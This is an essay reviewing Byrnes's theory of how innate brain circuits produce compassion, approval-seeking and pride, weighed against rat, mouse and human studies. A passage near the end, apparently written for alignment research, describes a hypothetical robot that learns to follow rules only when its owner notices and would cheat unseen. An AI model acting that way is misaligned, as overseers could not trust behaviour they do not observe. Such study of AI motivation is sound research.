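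Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a possible parallel in fruit flies. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. The fly brain therefore apparently trains many learners in parallel, each with its own signal, as Byrnes proposes. This doesn't show that the human amygdala works the same way. Byrnes also mentions a 2020 study in which some of the mushroom body's output cells received extra inputs that seem to bypass its randomly wired cells. If those inputs help with forecasting, a fly could forecast slightly better than chance from birth. He doubts that people have anything similar and says it would not change his broader argument.

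A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman used a simple innate cue to learn to recognise hands and gaze direction, without being given a concept of either. The program had a built-in detector for "mover" events, in which one moving thing makes another move. In videos of people handling objects, the movers were mostly hands, so the program could use these events as labels to learn what hands look like. It then learned which way a face was looking by relying on people's tendency to look at what they are handling. Unlike hands and gaze direction, however, another person's feelings are not visible.

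### Attention and adjustable learning

A predictor will learn a false association if an unrelated thought is active when the reaction occurs. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs into view. Without some safeguard, the predictor would connect the fright with Taylor Swift.

His third ingredient is control over attention and learning. A signal from an innate detector, such as the one for spiders, triggers the orienting reflex. This reflex turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces attention onto what the eyes see, so the visual parts of the cortex have to represent the scene and can't keep picturing a singer's new dress. At the same time, the predictor's learning switches on, so the predictor is corrected while the spider is in mind. When the person later remembers or imagines a spider, the predictor still makes a forecast but doesn't learn from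 it.

Byrnes thinks several pathways control attention, probably including cells that release acetylcholine into the cortex and thalamus. The steering subsystem might switch off learning by setting the error signal to zero, or there might be a separate signal for the learning rate. He says he doesn't know the details. He presents this ingredient as newer than the first two, but says he feels "pretty good" about it.

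In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone objected that attention isn't selective enough. A person who sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement is looking at the bike too, but few people would become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that the predictor would learn something about the bike. He thinks it would count the bike, the basement and the poor light as weak evidence of danger, and that any one of them alone might cause too little fear to notice. Seeing the same bike in the same basement again could cause more fear. He says spiders on five bikes in five places would create a noticeable fear of bikes, and many harmless encounters with bikes would remove it.

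Filial imprinting is an example of learning that switches on and off. Shortly after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that the bird has a predictor reserved for "mother". For a few hours, an innate visual detector trains this predictor on anything that looks roughly like a mother. After that, the error signal stays at zero, so the predictor keeps what it has learned. Its output rewards the gosling for staying close to that object. Byrnes offers this account as practice with the framework and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply.

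Some of that literature supports the separation between detector and learner. In 1984, Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe reported that damage to one part of a chick's forebrain greatly weakened a learned preference for a box but had much less effect on a learned preference for a stuffed hen. The attraction to hen-like things apparently comes partly from outside that region. But in other experiments, chicks sometimes switched to a new object later, so their learning may slow down rather than stop.

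### Brief readings of another person's feelings

Xiu's presence, or a thought of Xiu, can now switch on the conspecific flag, but the student's innate circuits still can't register that Xiu feels something pleasant. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this by using the student's concepts of her own feelings.

She begins by learning about herself. Her cortex sorts the sensations from her body into concepts such as pleasure, and she notices that pleasure and smiling go together. While she is attending to her own body, a predictor learns that the pleasure concept comes with the innate pleasure signal. Learning that feeling pleased predicts being pleased is almost trivial, but it gives the steering subsystem a usable output from a concept that was previously an unlabelled pattern.

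Then she sees Anna smile. The conspecific flag comes on and, for a fraction of a second, draws attention away from the student's own bodily sensations. Her pleasure concept no longer has to match how she feels, so other thoughts can activate it. Anna's smile activates it because the student already links smiles with pleasure, and the predictor then forecasts pleasure. The steering subsystem now receives both the flag and the forecast, and a circuit that requires both can treat the combination as "someone else seems pleased". Learning is off, so the predictor doesn't correct itself when no pleasure arrives from the student's own body.

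Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*, though he thinks even that name may overstate it. Anna's smile only has to bring the idea of pleasure to the student's mind; the student doesn't have to imagine being Anna or share her happiness. The same reading could lead to compassion, as in the circuit Byrnes proposes, or to envy or delight in a rival's misery, depending on what the next circuit does with it.

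The brain also has to keep a person's own reaction separate from its reading of someone else's feelings. In Byrnes's example, an employee has a tyrannical boss named Zoe. One predictor learns from the sight of Zoe to forecast the employee's own stress. Another uses concepts of bodily feelings and responds when Zoe seems stressed. He guesses that the first is in the amygdala and the second in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. He has no strong opinion about what turns attention away from the body, but mentions acetylcholine and serotonin as possibilities.

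Social drives can therefore respond directly only to what another person seems to feel. Even if the employee knows that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, an innate circuit can't use that information, because it has signals for things like pain, goosebumps and bodily alertness but not for saxophones.

Byrnes is less sure of this ingredient than of the others, and he has discarded one version of it. In *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?*, he looked for the marker of such moments in a person's spatial attention, an idea he now labels wrong. His case for the current version is mostly indirect. It seems right to him from introspection, since pride is strongest at the exact moment one imagines a friend being impressed. He also can't think of another way to build most social instincts from the parts he allows. Neither reason shows that the brain turns off this kind of learning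 at the right moments, and he cites no recordings of it doing so.

A reader proposed a simpler mechanism: innate detectors that read feelings directly from faces. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That counts against a system that relies only on faces, but blind people can still hear laughter and crying. Innate detectors for such sounds could provide some of the readings or help train the predictors. Neither kind of detector would explain the student's reaction to Jun's news, because Jun only reported what Xiu thinks.

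### Whether empathy would arise without a special mechanism

Beren Millidge, who works on AI and neuroscience, thinks much of this machinery may be unnecessary. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he points out that a brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to generalise. An efficient brain would also use many of the same concepts for itself and for others, because separate versions would take about twice the storage and data. If "I am in pain" and "Anna is in pain" have similar representations, a brain that learns to dislike the first may come to dislike the second too. Empathy would then begin as a useful error in generalising, which evolution could strengthen towards relatives or suppress towards rivals.

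Millidge points out that people empathise more with those who resemble them. He also cites a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian teenagers, which found an early empathic response to both groups, followed by a weaker response to the opposing group. These results fit his theory, but they would also fit a deliberate mechanism that starts with a quick reading and then takes account of who the person is.

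Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that the mistake would not last. Tofu and feta look alike, but people who have eaten both don't keep liking feta just because they like tofu. The thoughts "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are also easy to tell apart, and only the first comes with food in one's own stomach. He accepts that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one.

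He expects this to fade for the same reason that an unrewarded cue should lose its value for a rat. If the baby's critic values the sight of another person's hug at 0.8 and corrects a fifth of its error each time, then after n hugs without reward

V = 0.8 × (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

The value is 0.64 after one hug, 0.26 after five and about 0.09 after ten.

The result changes if a predictor comes before the reward signal. The sight of the hug activates the baby's own concept of pleasure, and the predictor forecasts pleasure at, say, 0.8. The steering subsystem responds with a real reward of 0.8. The critic's error is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so its value estimate does not change. Even if the critic had started at zero, ten hugs would raise its estimate to about 0.71.

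*Social drives 1*, a post from November 2025, makes the same point about fear. If people could generalise only in the critic, someone who saw a spider and then closed their eyes would soon learn to feel fine, because an unseen spider would bring no punishment. With a predictor before the reward signal, believing that a spider is near is unpleasant in itself. But if the predictor kept learning at those moments, its forecast of someone else's pleasure would fade just as the critic's value would. Byrnes's explanation of lasting concern for others therefore depends on the learning switch, one of the less certain parts of his theory.

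Simulations support the general idea of a learned source of reward. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) had artificial agents learn from social feedback, as a child might from a caregiver. The feedback also trained an internal model to produce rewards. When the feedback stopped, this model kept the agents from losing what they had learned. But the model learned from social rewards that someone else supplied, whereas Byrnes has to explain how the brain produces such rewards in the first place.

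Songbirds may do something similar. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues played a distorting sound over one syllable of zebra finches' songs. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a syllable that was often distorted was left undistorted. The birds received no food or other outside reward. Marblestone describes the signal as a comparison with the song a young bird memorised from its tutor, and adds that the error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. He thinks the bird has learned an evaluator that then trains its singing. This is good evidence that reward signals in an animal's brain can depend on something it has learned, but it doesn't show that birds or people get rewards from reading one another's feelings.

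Millidge replied to Byrnes that some further mechanism may keep the empathic response from being corrected away. Byrnes found the reply vague, but it brings their positions much closer, since Byrnes's own theory proposes such a mechanism.

Byrnes's post doesn't address Sotala's argument in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, which relies on simulation instead of confusion between oneself and others. For example, two people carrying a table across a room each have to predict which end the other will take. Sotala thinks a mind that can make such predictions needs only an extra component to care about other people's wishes, one that makes it feel pleasure when they get what they want. Byrnes could accept much of that, because his theory also adds a fairly small circuit to abilities the brain already has.

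Sotala and Byrnes disagree about how much caring ordinary social simulation produces without an innate drive to reward it. Sotala thinks it produces a weak form of caring, such as holding a door for a stranger in a city one will never visit again. Byrnes accepts that people simulate others by default, but he thinks any pleasure in the result would fade unless an innate drive rewarded it. Sotala's example doesn't settle the disagreement, because the person holding the door has whatever social drives humans are born with. A better test would be an artificial learner that had to predict people closely but got no reward from their happiness. If it stayed considerate after long experience, even when it gained nothing by it, Byrnes would be wrong.

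One commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argued that kindness earns rewards almost everywhere because people who receive it tend to return it, so a child could learn to be kind and have no reason to unlearn it. Byrnes replied that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change, and that teenagers are notorious for neglecting their parents' happiness even while still depending on them. The commenter's explanation also makes kindness depend on what it brings in return, so a learner that no longer needed anyone's help would have much less reason to stay kind.

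## Compassion: the proposed circuit and the evidence

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a single innate circuit, the compassion/spite circuit, that turns the brief reading of another person's feelings into reward or punishment. He is much less confident about this circuit than about the four ingredients it uses, and he calls his examples of particular instincts "oversimplified at best".

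The circuit combines the reading with two other signals. The friend–enemy parameter is a hypothesised innate signal that sets whether the other person's pleasure feels good or bad. A positive value goes with feeling on the same team, a mildly negative one with hatred, and an extremely negative one with an urge to attack at once. Physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that rises when something seems important, sets how strong the reaction is. Byrnes draws all this as boxes and arrows. The following equation is a simplification of his diagrams:

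reward = arousal × friend–enemy × apparent pleasure

Let arousal run from 0 to 1 and the other two from −1 to +1. Suppose the student sees three people who all look equally miserable, at −0.6. She feels friendly towards her boss and her neighbour, but dealings with her boss matter more to her. The third person is an enemy who alarms her as much as her boss does. With invented numbers:

boss: 0.9 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.27

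neighbour: 0.3 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.09

enemy: 0.9 × (−0.5) × (−0.6) = +0.27

Her boss's misery bothers her three times as much as her neighbour's, and her enemy's misery pleases her. If her boss cheers up, the −0.27 she gets from the boss's misery disappears, so she has a reason to help.

The arousal in the equation is her own, specifically the split-second jump when she recognises someone rather than her general alertness that day. Byrnes thinks this jump comes from the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem. He also thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed, and simple multiplication can't represent this.

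Byrnes leaves most of the calculation of the friend–enemy parameter to other circuits, which he hasn't worked out. One of them might move a person towards "friend" whenever thoughts of that person coincide with something good. Someone who feeds the student when she is hungry would become a friend, even if she had no social feelings towards them at first. He expects the parameter to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, probably in the medial hypothalamus.

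### Four rewards from one circuit

The circuit's effects also depend on what the other person is thinking about. It tends to react most strongly when someone turns to the student or makes eye contact, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes therefore sorts its rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
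|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval reward: I want my friends to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

These are names for groups of occasions when one circuit fires, so the brain needn't contain a separate part for each. Byrnes finds the single circuit elegant but says there could equally well have been two, three or seven. If there is only one, a programmer could remove both hostile rewards by never letting the friend–enemy value fall below zero, but if there are several, copying sympathy might not also copy approval.

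### Why sympathy also rewards looking away

Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. Each one changes a different part of the calculation for the student's boss, which started at −0.27:

| What happens | Change in the calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks about something else | The circuit has nothing to react to | 0 |
| She notices her boss but doesn't see a person | The "thinking of a conspecific" flag stays off | 0 |
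| She comes to see her boss as an enemy | Friend–enemy falls to −0.5 | +0.27 |
| She comes to see her boss as unimportant | Arousal falls to 0.1 | −0.03 |
| She persuades herself that her boss is fine | Apparent pleasure rises to 0 | 0 |

The second can happen when someone attends to a stranger's deformity instead of their face, or thinks of a person as a kind of automaton. Byrnes regards this as one source of dehumanisation.

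Every change in the table feels better to the student than −0.27, so the circuit rewards all of them. Comforting her boss might take an hour, but looking out of the window removes the same discomfort in a second. The circuit rewards turning against her boss even more, at least until her boss cheers up. None of this has to be deliberate, because a planner that learns which thoughts bring relief will tend to return to them. Byrnes thinks people use all five escapes in practice.

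Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking. Part of his answer is approval reward, since it is pleasant to imagine that others would admire one's compassion. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention on a problem, and love or a general wish for company may keep them near a suffering friend. Sympathy reward alone therefore doesn't reliably lead people to help. It also doesn't explain why helpers often end up feeling better than before they noticed the problem, because relieving someone's misery only brings the reward back to zero. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to approval.

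Sympathy can also be misplaced. Byrnes's examples are concern for teddy bears and Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA. Even when the other person has feelings, sympathy can lead to bad decisions. It favours the person in view over someone else whom the help will harm, and immediate relief over that person's later interests. It gives people some motive to slip a happiness drug into a sad friend's drink against the friend's wishes, though Byrnes thinks the desire for approval is usually stronger here. It also lets a skilled actor manipulate anyone who cares about them.

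Byrnes also uses sympathy to explain why people tend to condemn anyone who gets involved with a problem and doesn't solve it, even if they made it a little better. A blogger called Jai named this tendency the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics". Byrnes thinks people learn early to sort others into friends and enemies by whether they are upset by a companion's trouble. Someone who never meets a suffering person gives no sign of how they would react, but someone who meets him, helps a little and calmly leaves him in misery looks like an enemy. If they fail to solve his problems but weep about it on television, people tend to forgive them. This fits familiar experience, but so would a simpler account in which people just expect more from those in a position to help.

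### Rats that free other rats

Experiments on rodents can test parts of the circuit, since rats and mice sometimes help one another. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, shut a rat in a clear plastic tube in the middle of an arena. A second, free rat could release it by pushing open a door that normally opened only from outside. They repeated this for an hour a day over 12 days and counted a free rat as an "opener" if it opened the door at least three times, including on two consecutive days. All the free rats were white Sprague-Dawleys, and some of the trapped ones were black-and-white Long-Evans rats.

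| Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|
| White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Black-and-white cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Black-and-white stranger, when the free rat had once lived with another of that strain | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white stranger, when the free rat had never met that strain | 4 of 16 |
| Black-and-white stranger, when the free rat had grown up with that strain | 5 of 8 |
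| White stranger, when the free rat had grown up with black-and-white rats | 1 of 8 |

Living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks apparently made white rats help others that looked like it. In Byrnes's terms, pleasant company could have moved the friend–enemy parameter towards "friend", and a predictor could have extended the change to similar animals. Rats that released others also fought less with them.

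The last two rows suggest that rats aren't born favouring their own strain, but that result is weaker than it looks. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues' chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.12. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others.

The experiment offers little support for arousal as a multiplier. Free rats moved around more before releasing a cagemate than before releasing a stranger of a familiar type, which Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues took as a sign of greater arousal. But the rats were no more likely to open the door for a cagemate. Movement is a crude measure of arousal, though, and door-opening is a yes-or-no outcome, so the experiment could easily miss a difference in motivation.

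A free rat might also open the door because it wants company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued for this explanation in 2014. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested it by having the trapped rat escape into a separate compartment behind a perforated divider. Five of 8 rats became openers for a cagemate and 4 of 8 for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, using a slightly different definition of an opener. None of the 8 rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second group of 56 rats, 31 became openers, again with no clear difference between cagemates and strangers.

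So rats will free another rat even when they can't touch it afterwards. But the preference for familiar strains, the best evidence in the 2014 study for anything like a friend–enemy parameter, disappeared when contact was prevented. Adult rats may have left strangers in the tube because they didn't want to meet them, not because they cared less about their distress. With groups of eight, a real difference could easily have been missed, and rats opened the door less consistently for strangers in that part of the study. The larger second group makes a missed difference less likely.

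Ruzal and colleagues also used engineered receptors to suppress the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, in rats doing the original version of the task. Five of eight still learned to free their companions, but afterwards they spent less time sniffing and following them. Wanting company and wanting to free a trapped rat therefore seem to depend on partly different circuits. It remains unclear why the rats open the door. The trapped rat's smell or calls might be unpleasant to the free rat, and opening the door might bring relief by calming the trapped animal or letting it move further away. A simple innate reaction to distress signals could produce that relief without the free rat recognizing what the other feels.

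### Food for a partner and shocks to a neighbour

A rat that gives food to a calm companion isn't doing so to escape the companion's distress. Cristina Márquez and colleagues studied this kind of giving in *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients* (2015). One rat controlled the doors in a pair of mazes. If it went to one side, only it got food. If it went to the other, it got the same amount and its partner got food too. According to the study's press release, *Lending a hand, or a paw* (2015), the rats chose to feed their partners about 70 per cent of the time, and only 1 of the 15 consistently chose selfishly.

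This happened only if the partner could show which side it wanted. When the researchers trained partners to head for one side but fed them on both, the choosers ignored that preference. They seem to have responded to the combination of a partner trying to get food and then receiving it, which is close to reacting to another animal's pleasure. But the choosers also spent more time investigating their partners after selfish choices, so a partner that missed out may have been distracting or unpleasant to be near. Byrnes offers a simpler possibility, that rats make a particular squeak when happy and other rats find it innately rewarding.

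In *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015) replaced the partner with a toy in some trials. Rats chose the option that put food on both sides more often when the partner was live, so they weren't simply drawn to the side with more food. There is less evidence that rats will give up their own food to help another. An earlier experiment had suggested that rats would free a companion even though it would then eat some of their food. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically by offering rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a cagemate. The rats worked for both, but the researchers found no altruistic sharing.

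Rats will make a small sacrifice to avoid hurting one another. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, let rats choose between two levers that gave equal food, one of which was harder to press. They then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a rat next door. On average the rats used that lever less, and 9 of the 24 changed their choices by more than chance would explain. When the neighbour received shocks at random moments instead, the rats kept their old preference. Other rats switched from a lever that gave two pellets to one that gave a single pellet, but they did not switch when the first lever gave three.

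The rats protected strangers about as much as cagemates, although the strangers were of a familiar strain. Most of the effect depended on the rats having received shocks before the experiment. Without that experience, the group showed no significant change, though 2 of 14 rats did switch levers. This fits Byrnes's theory, because an animal has to learn what its own pain is like before it can use that concept to read another's. But it also fits ordinary fear learning, since the neighbour's squeals may have reminded the rats of their own shocks, and they may have changed levers to avoid the reminder.

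The effect also shrank when the researchers injected a drug that temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex. Earlier work had found cells there that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. The result fits Byrnes's guess about where the brain reads other people's feelings, but it doesn't distinguish his proposal from other theories of shared pain, which also rely on this region.

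*Anterior Cingulate Cortex Mediates State-Dependent Prioritization of Distressed Conspecifics* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice normally turn to a distressed animal before others, but do so less after being stressed themselves. Increasing activity in the anterior cingulate restored the preference. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a later step, caring for the distressed animal. Mice whose own stressed state matched that of a cagemate in pain groomed it and licked its injury. This behaviour depended on a pathway from the hypothalamus through the amygdala to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Byrnes's theory requires this kind of connection between a companion's distress and the reward system. But the caring mice were in a similar state themselves,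 whereas his circuit is supposed to register another's distress without the observer having to share it.

*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, a review of this research, concludes that rodents show emotional contagion, in which one animal's distress produces distress in another. It is still unclear whether they also have empathy, which includes some awareness that the distress belongs to the other animal.

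### Mice with unconscious companions

Several teams reported in 2025 that mice show behaviour that resembles first aid. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, put mice with anaesthetised cagemates. The mice sniffed and groomed their cagemates and licked their eyes, but spent more time gripping the cagemates' tongues with their teeth and repeatedly dragging them out. Anaesthetised mice with a companion got back on their feet sooner than those left alone. They also recovered faster when the experimenters pinched their tongues, but pinching a paw or the skin of the back made no significant difference. Males treated strangers and cagemates alike, but females dragged strangers' tongues less often than cagemates'.

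The treatment clearly helps the unconscious mouse, but it is harder to tell whether the other mouse is trying to help. In a separate study in *Science*, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues also saw mice lick unresponsive cagemates and pull at their tongues. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points out that the unresponsive animals in that experiment lay on their backs, which mice rarely do when resting. The supposedly sleeping mice, which attracted little of this attention, lay on their bellies. An open mouth in an unusual position may simply prompt grooming, which could lead to pulling at the tongue or removing debris. Arakawa adds that mice also eat one another under some conditions, and that anyone who takes the tongue-pulling as evidence of a wish to rescue would have to take the cannibalism as evidence of a wish to murder.

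The mice in the *Science* study treated dead cagemates, also on their backs, much as they treated unconscious ones. Cao and colleagues found no such behaviour towards dead mice. Posture alone might explain the first result but would not easily explain the second if the animals lay the same way. Even then, the mice could have been responding to warmth or breath. To show that the mice want their companion to recover, researchers would have to let them choose between two actions that feel alike to perform, only one of which wakes the companion.

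Behaviour that looks like compassion may have another motive. Mice will gnaw through a paper lid to release a cagemate from a tube, and they get faster with practice. The earlier study *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* attributes this to an interest in the tube itself. Giving the mice oxytocin, a hormone often linked with social bonding, did not make them quicker.

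### The search for a friend–enemy signal

Experiments on helping test only the friendly half of the circuit. Byrnes says he couldn't immediately find evidence that rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate, rather than just threatening and attacking them in fixed ways, and that rats may have only a compassion circuit. In the nearest result, Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues reported in 2016 that male mice would learn to poke their noses into a port to reach a weaker male they could attack, but those mice may have enjoyed fighting without caring how the loser felt.

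The evidence in people is more direct. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a money game with two actors, one fair and one unfair, and then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful shocks. When the unfair player was shocked, men showed less of the usual response to pain and more activity in a reward region, especially if they wanted revenge. Women showed no such increase. A change of sign would produce the men's pattern, but the pattern could also reflect satisfaction that a cheat had got what he deserved.

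No study has identified neurons that act as the friend–enemy parameter. Some cells in the hypothalamus trigger attacks, but Byrnes's proposal requires cells that change the value an animal places on another's feelings. If researchers found such cells in rats, switching them artificially should make a rat that works to spare its neighbour a shock work to deliver one instead, without changing how well it notices the neighbour's pain.

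### Psychopathy as a natural test

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes shallow emotions, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and often a long history of antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it in prisoners with Robert Hare's checklist, which rates 20 traits from 0 to 2. Psychopathy is the nearest thing to a natural test of whether people can be intelligent without much concern for others. In 2019 Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled many studies and found a correlation of only about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Differences in psychopathy therefore account for about half of one per cent of the variation in intelligence test scores.

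This supports Byrnes's claim that a mind can be capable without being kind, but it doesn't show that psychopaths lack a particular circuit. In the equation, their concern could be weak because their arousal is low, because they regard few people as friends, or because they don't register what others feel. If low arousal is the cause, it would shrink all four social rewards, so psychopaths should also care little about admiration and get little pleasure from an enemy's defeat.

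In 1997, James Blair and colleagues tried to separate some of these possibilities by showing pictures to 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 without, and measuring how much their skin sweated. The psychopathic group responded less to pictures of people in distress but normally to threatening ones. This suggests a specific problem with responding to other people's distress, not a general lack of arousal. Michael Lorber's 2004 review of the wider research found that psychopathy went with somewhat weaker sweating responses overall, but had no reliable link with resting heart rate.

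Attention may matter as well. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders as they watched films of one hand caressing, hitting or rejecting another. Brain regions involved in the viewers' own feelings and movements responded less than in other men. When the researchers asked them to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seem able to simulate another person's feelings, but may not do so spontaneously. Byrnes's circuit depends on spontaneous simulation, because an innate reward has to work without instructions.

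The amygdala has long been the leading candidate for the brain region behind psychopathy, because early imaging studies found it smaller or less active in people with the condition. Later studies often found neither difference, and a 2022 review by Philip Deming, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found mostly null results. A woman known as S.M., who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease, feels very little fear in most situations but is friendly and not at all callous. Damage to the amygdala therefore doesn't by itself remove concern for others, at least in an adult who grew up with some of it intact. Even the basic picture of psychopathy is in dispute. A 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues found little support for the common belief that people who score highly on Hare's checklist have no conscience.

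Genes seem to influence how much children care. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied 3,687 pairs of British twins and estimated that genes explained about two thirds of the gap between the most callous and unemotional seven-year-olds and other children. The genes themselves have been much harder to find. Studies of single candidates, such as the oxytocin receptor gene, have given inconsistent results. In 2013 Viding's group scanned the whole genome and could attribute only 7 per cent of the variation to common genetic differences, an estimate they couldn't distinguish from zero. The twin method may overstate the influence of genes, or the scan may have missed rarer variants that are responsible. Even so, a heritable trait needn't come from a social circuit, because a child who is born fearless may also be harder to teach to care.

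Adopted children inherit their birth parents' genes but are raised by other people. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adoptive families and reported in 2016 that toddlers were more callous if their birth mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour. The link was much weaker when the adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged the child.

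## Approval-seeking, pride and norm-following

Praise can only influence a child who wants it. Byrnes used to treat the wish to be liked as a separate innate drive, which looked hard to explain because an innate circuit would have to detect that Xiu is pleased with the student, not merely that Xiu is pleased. He argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the timing of the compassion circuit's reactions lets it produce this wish with no extra parts.

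### How the compassion circuit could make people want approval

Suppose Xiu looks up and meets the student's eye. On Byrnes's account, an innate eye-contact detector in the student's brainstem switches on her "thinking of a conspecific" flag and raises her arousal, so her circuit reacts strongly to whatever Xiu seems to feel. If Xiu smiles, the student gets a reward, and the smile is probably about the student, because Xiu is almost certainly thinking about her at that moment. The same happens when someone turns to face the student, or walks up and says "hey".

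Her strongest social rewards tend to arrive when other people are thinking about her, so she learns to value their good opinion. She can learn this without any brain signal that means "this is about me". Her short-term predictors extend the reaction to people who aren't there, which is why Jun's news about Xiu can thrill her.

There is some evidence for the detector. In 2002 Teresa Farroni and colleagues reported that babies two to five days old looked longer at a face whose eyes met theirs than at one looking away. But a baby can look at a person's face without caring what that person thinks, so this supports only the first part of Byrnes's explanation.

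Byrnes thinks how much people want someone's approval depends on how important the interaction feels, as long as the other person isn't an enemy. He once thought people wanted approval mainly from those they like or admire. On his current view, a compliment from a boss can delight someone who only mildly likes that boss. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a visiting four-year-old idolised him.

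### Credit, status and norms

Helping a friend tends to make that friend pleased with you, so approval reward makes people want to help and to get credit for it. If the student has damaged something of Anna's, her blame will be unpleasant, and the student can avoid it by repairing the damage or hiding it. Byrnes traces flattery, sugar-coating and feigned ignorance to the same reward.

People may also be glad to see the student when she hasn't done anything for them. Byrnes thinks people seek prestige because they enjoy this general regard. He attributes the wish to be feared to a separate circuit that rewards other people's submission.

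Approval reward also encourages people to follow norms, but mostly those of their friends and idols. Byrnes's example is 13-year-olds, who copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. He thinks most rebels have simply taken their norms from someone else. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this starts the spread of norms. Neither account implies that the norms are good, since the same drive can favour honesty in one group and ruthlessness in another.

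People can escape disapproval, as they can a friend's suffering, without fixing the cause. They can avoid their critics or decide that they don't matter. Powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes thinks even a frank subordinate can become a flatterer out of a wish for an important person's approval.

### Pride when nobody is watching

The student can get a little approval reward just by imagining that Xiu sees her now. Byrnes calls this pride, and he guesses that some people do it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. His evidence is partly his own behaviour. When someone important to him compliments a blog post, he wants to reread it at once, and he thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

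*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a March 2026 post by Byrnes, explains how imagined approval can reward an act regardless of its results. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked. But Alex has to think about the trick before he can carry it out, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad now, even if Alex is sure it would succeed. Byrnes adds that other motives may still outweigh this feeling.

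*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* contrasts Alex with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it has followed a rule. It predicts that the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following rules, but would not object to cheating unseen. The two differ because approval reward responds to Alex's thoughts, while the robot's reward depends only on what its owner sees.

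Byrnes uses the same idea to explain how people can save for a car or study for a distant career. They feel proud of the first step, so they don't have to wait years for a reward. Pride may be part of the explanation, but a critic that has learned to value the car could also make saving attractive.

Pride also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he may think of walking as what he truly wants and reading as a bad habit, or the reverse if they admire readers. Byrnes's explanation is that when people think about themselves, they usually imagine how they look to others, so a desire that others would admire feels good to have.

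*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two routes to a particular kind of pride. Bob, for example, may become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then enjoy imagining their approval. Byrnes is still unsure how the second route works in detail, though the answer matters for choosing what a machine takes pride in.

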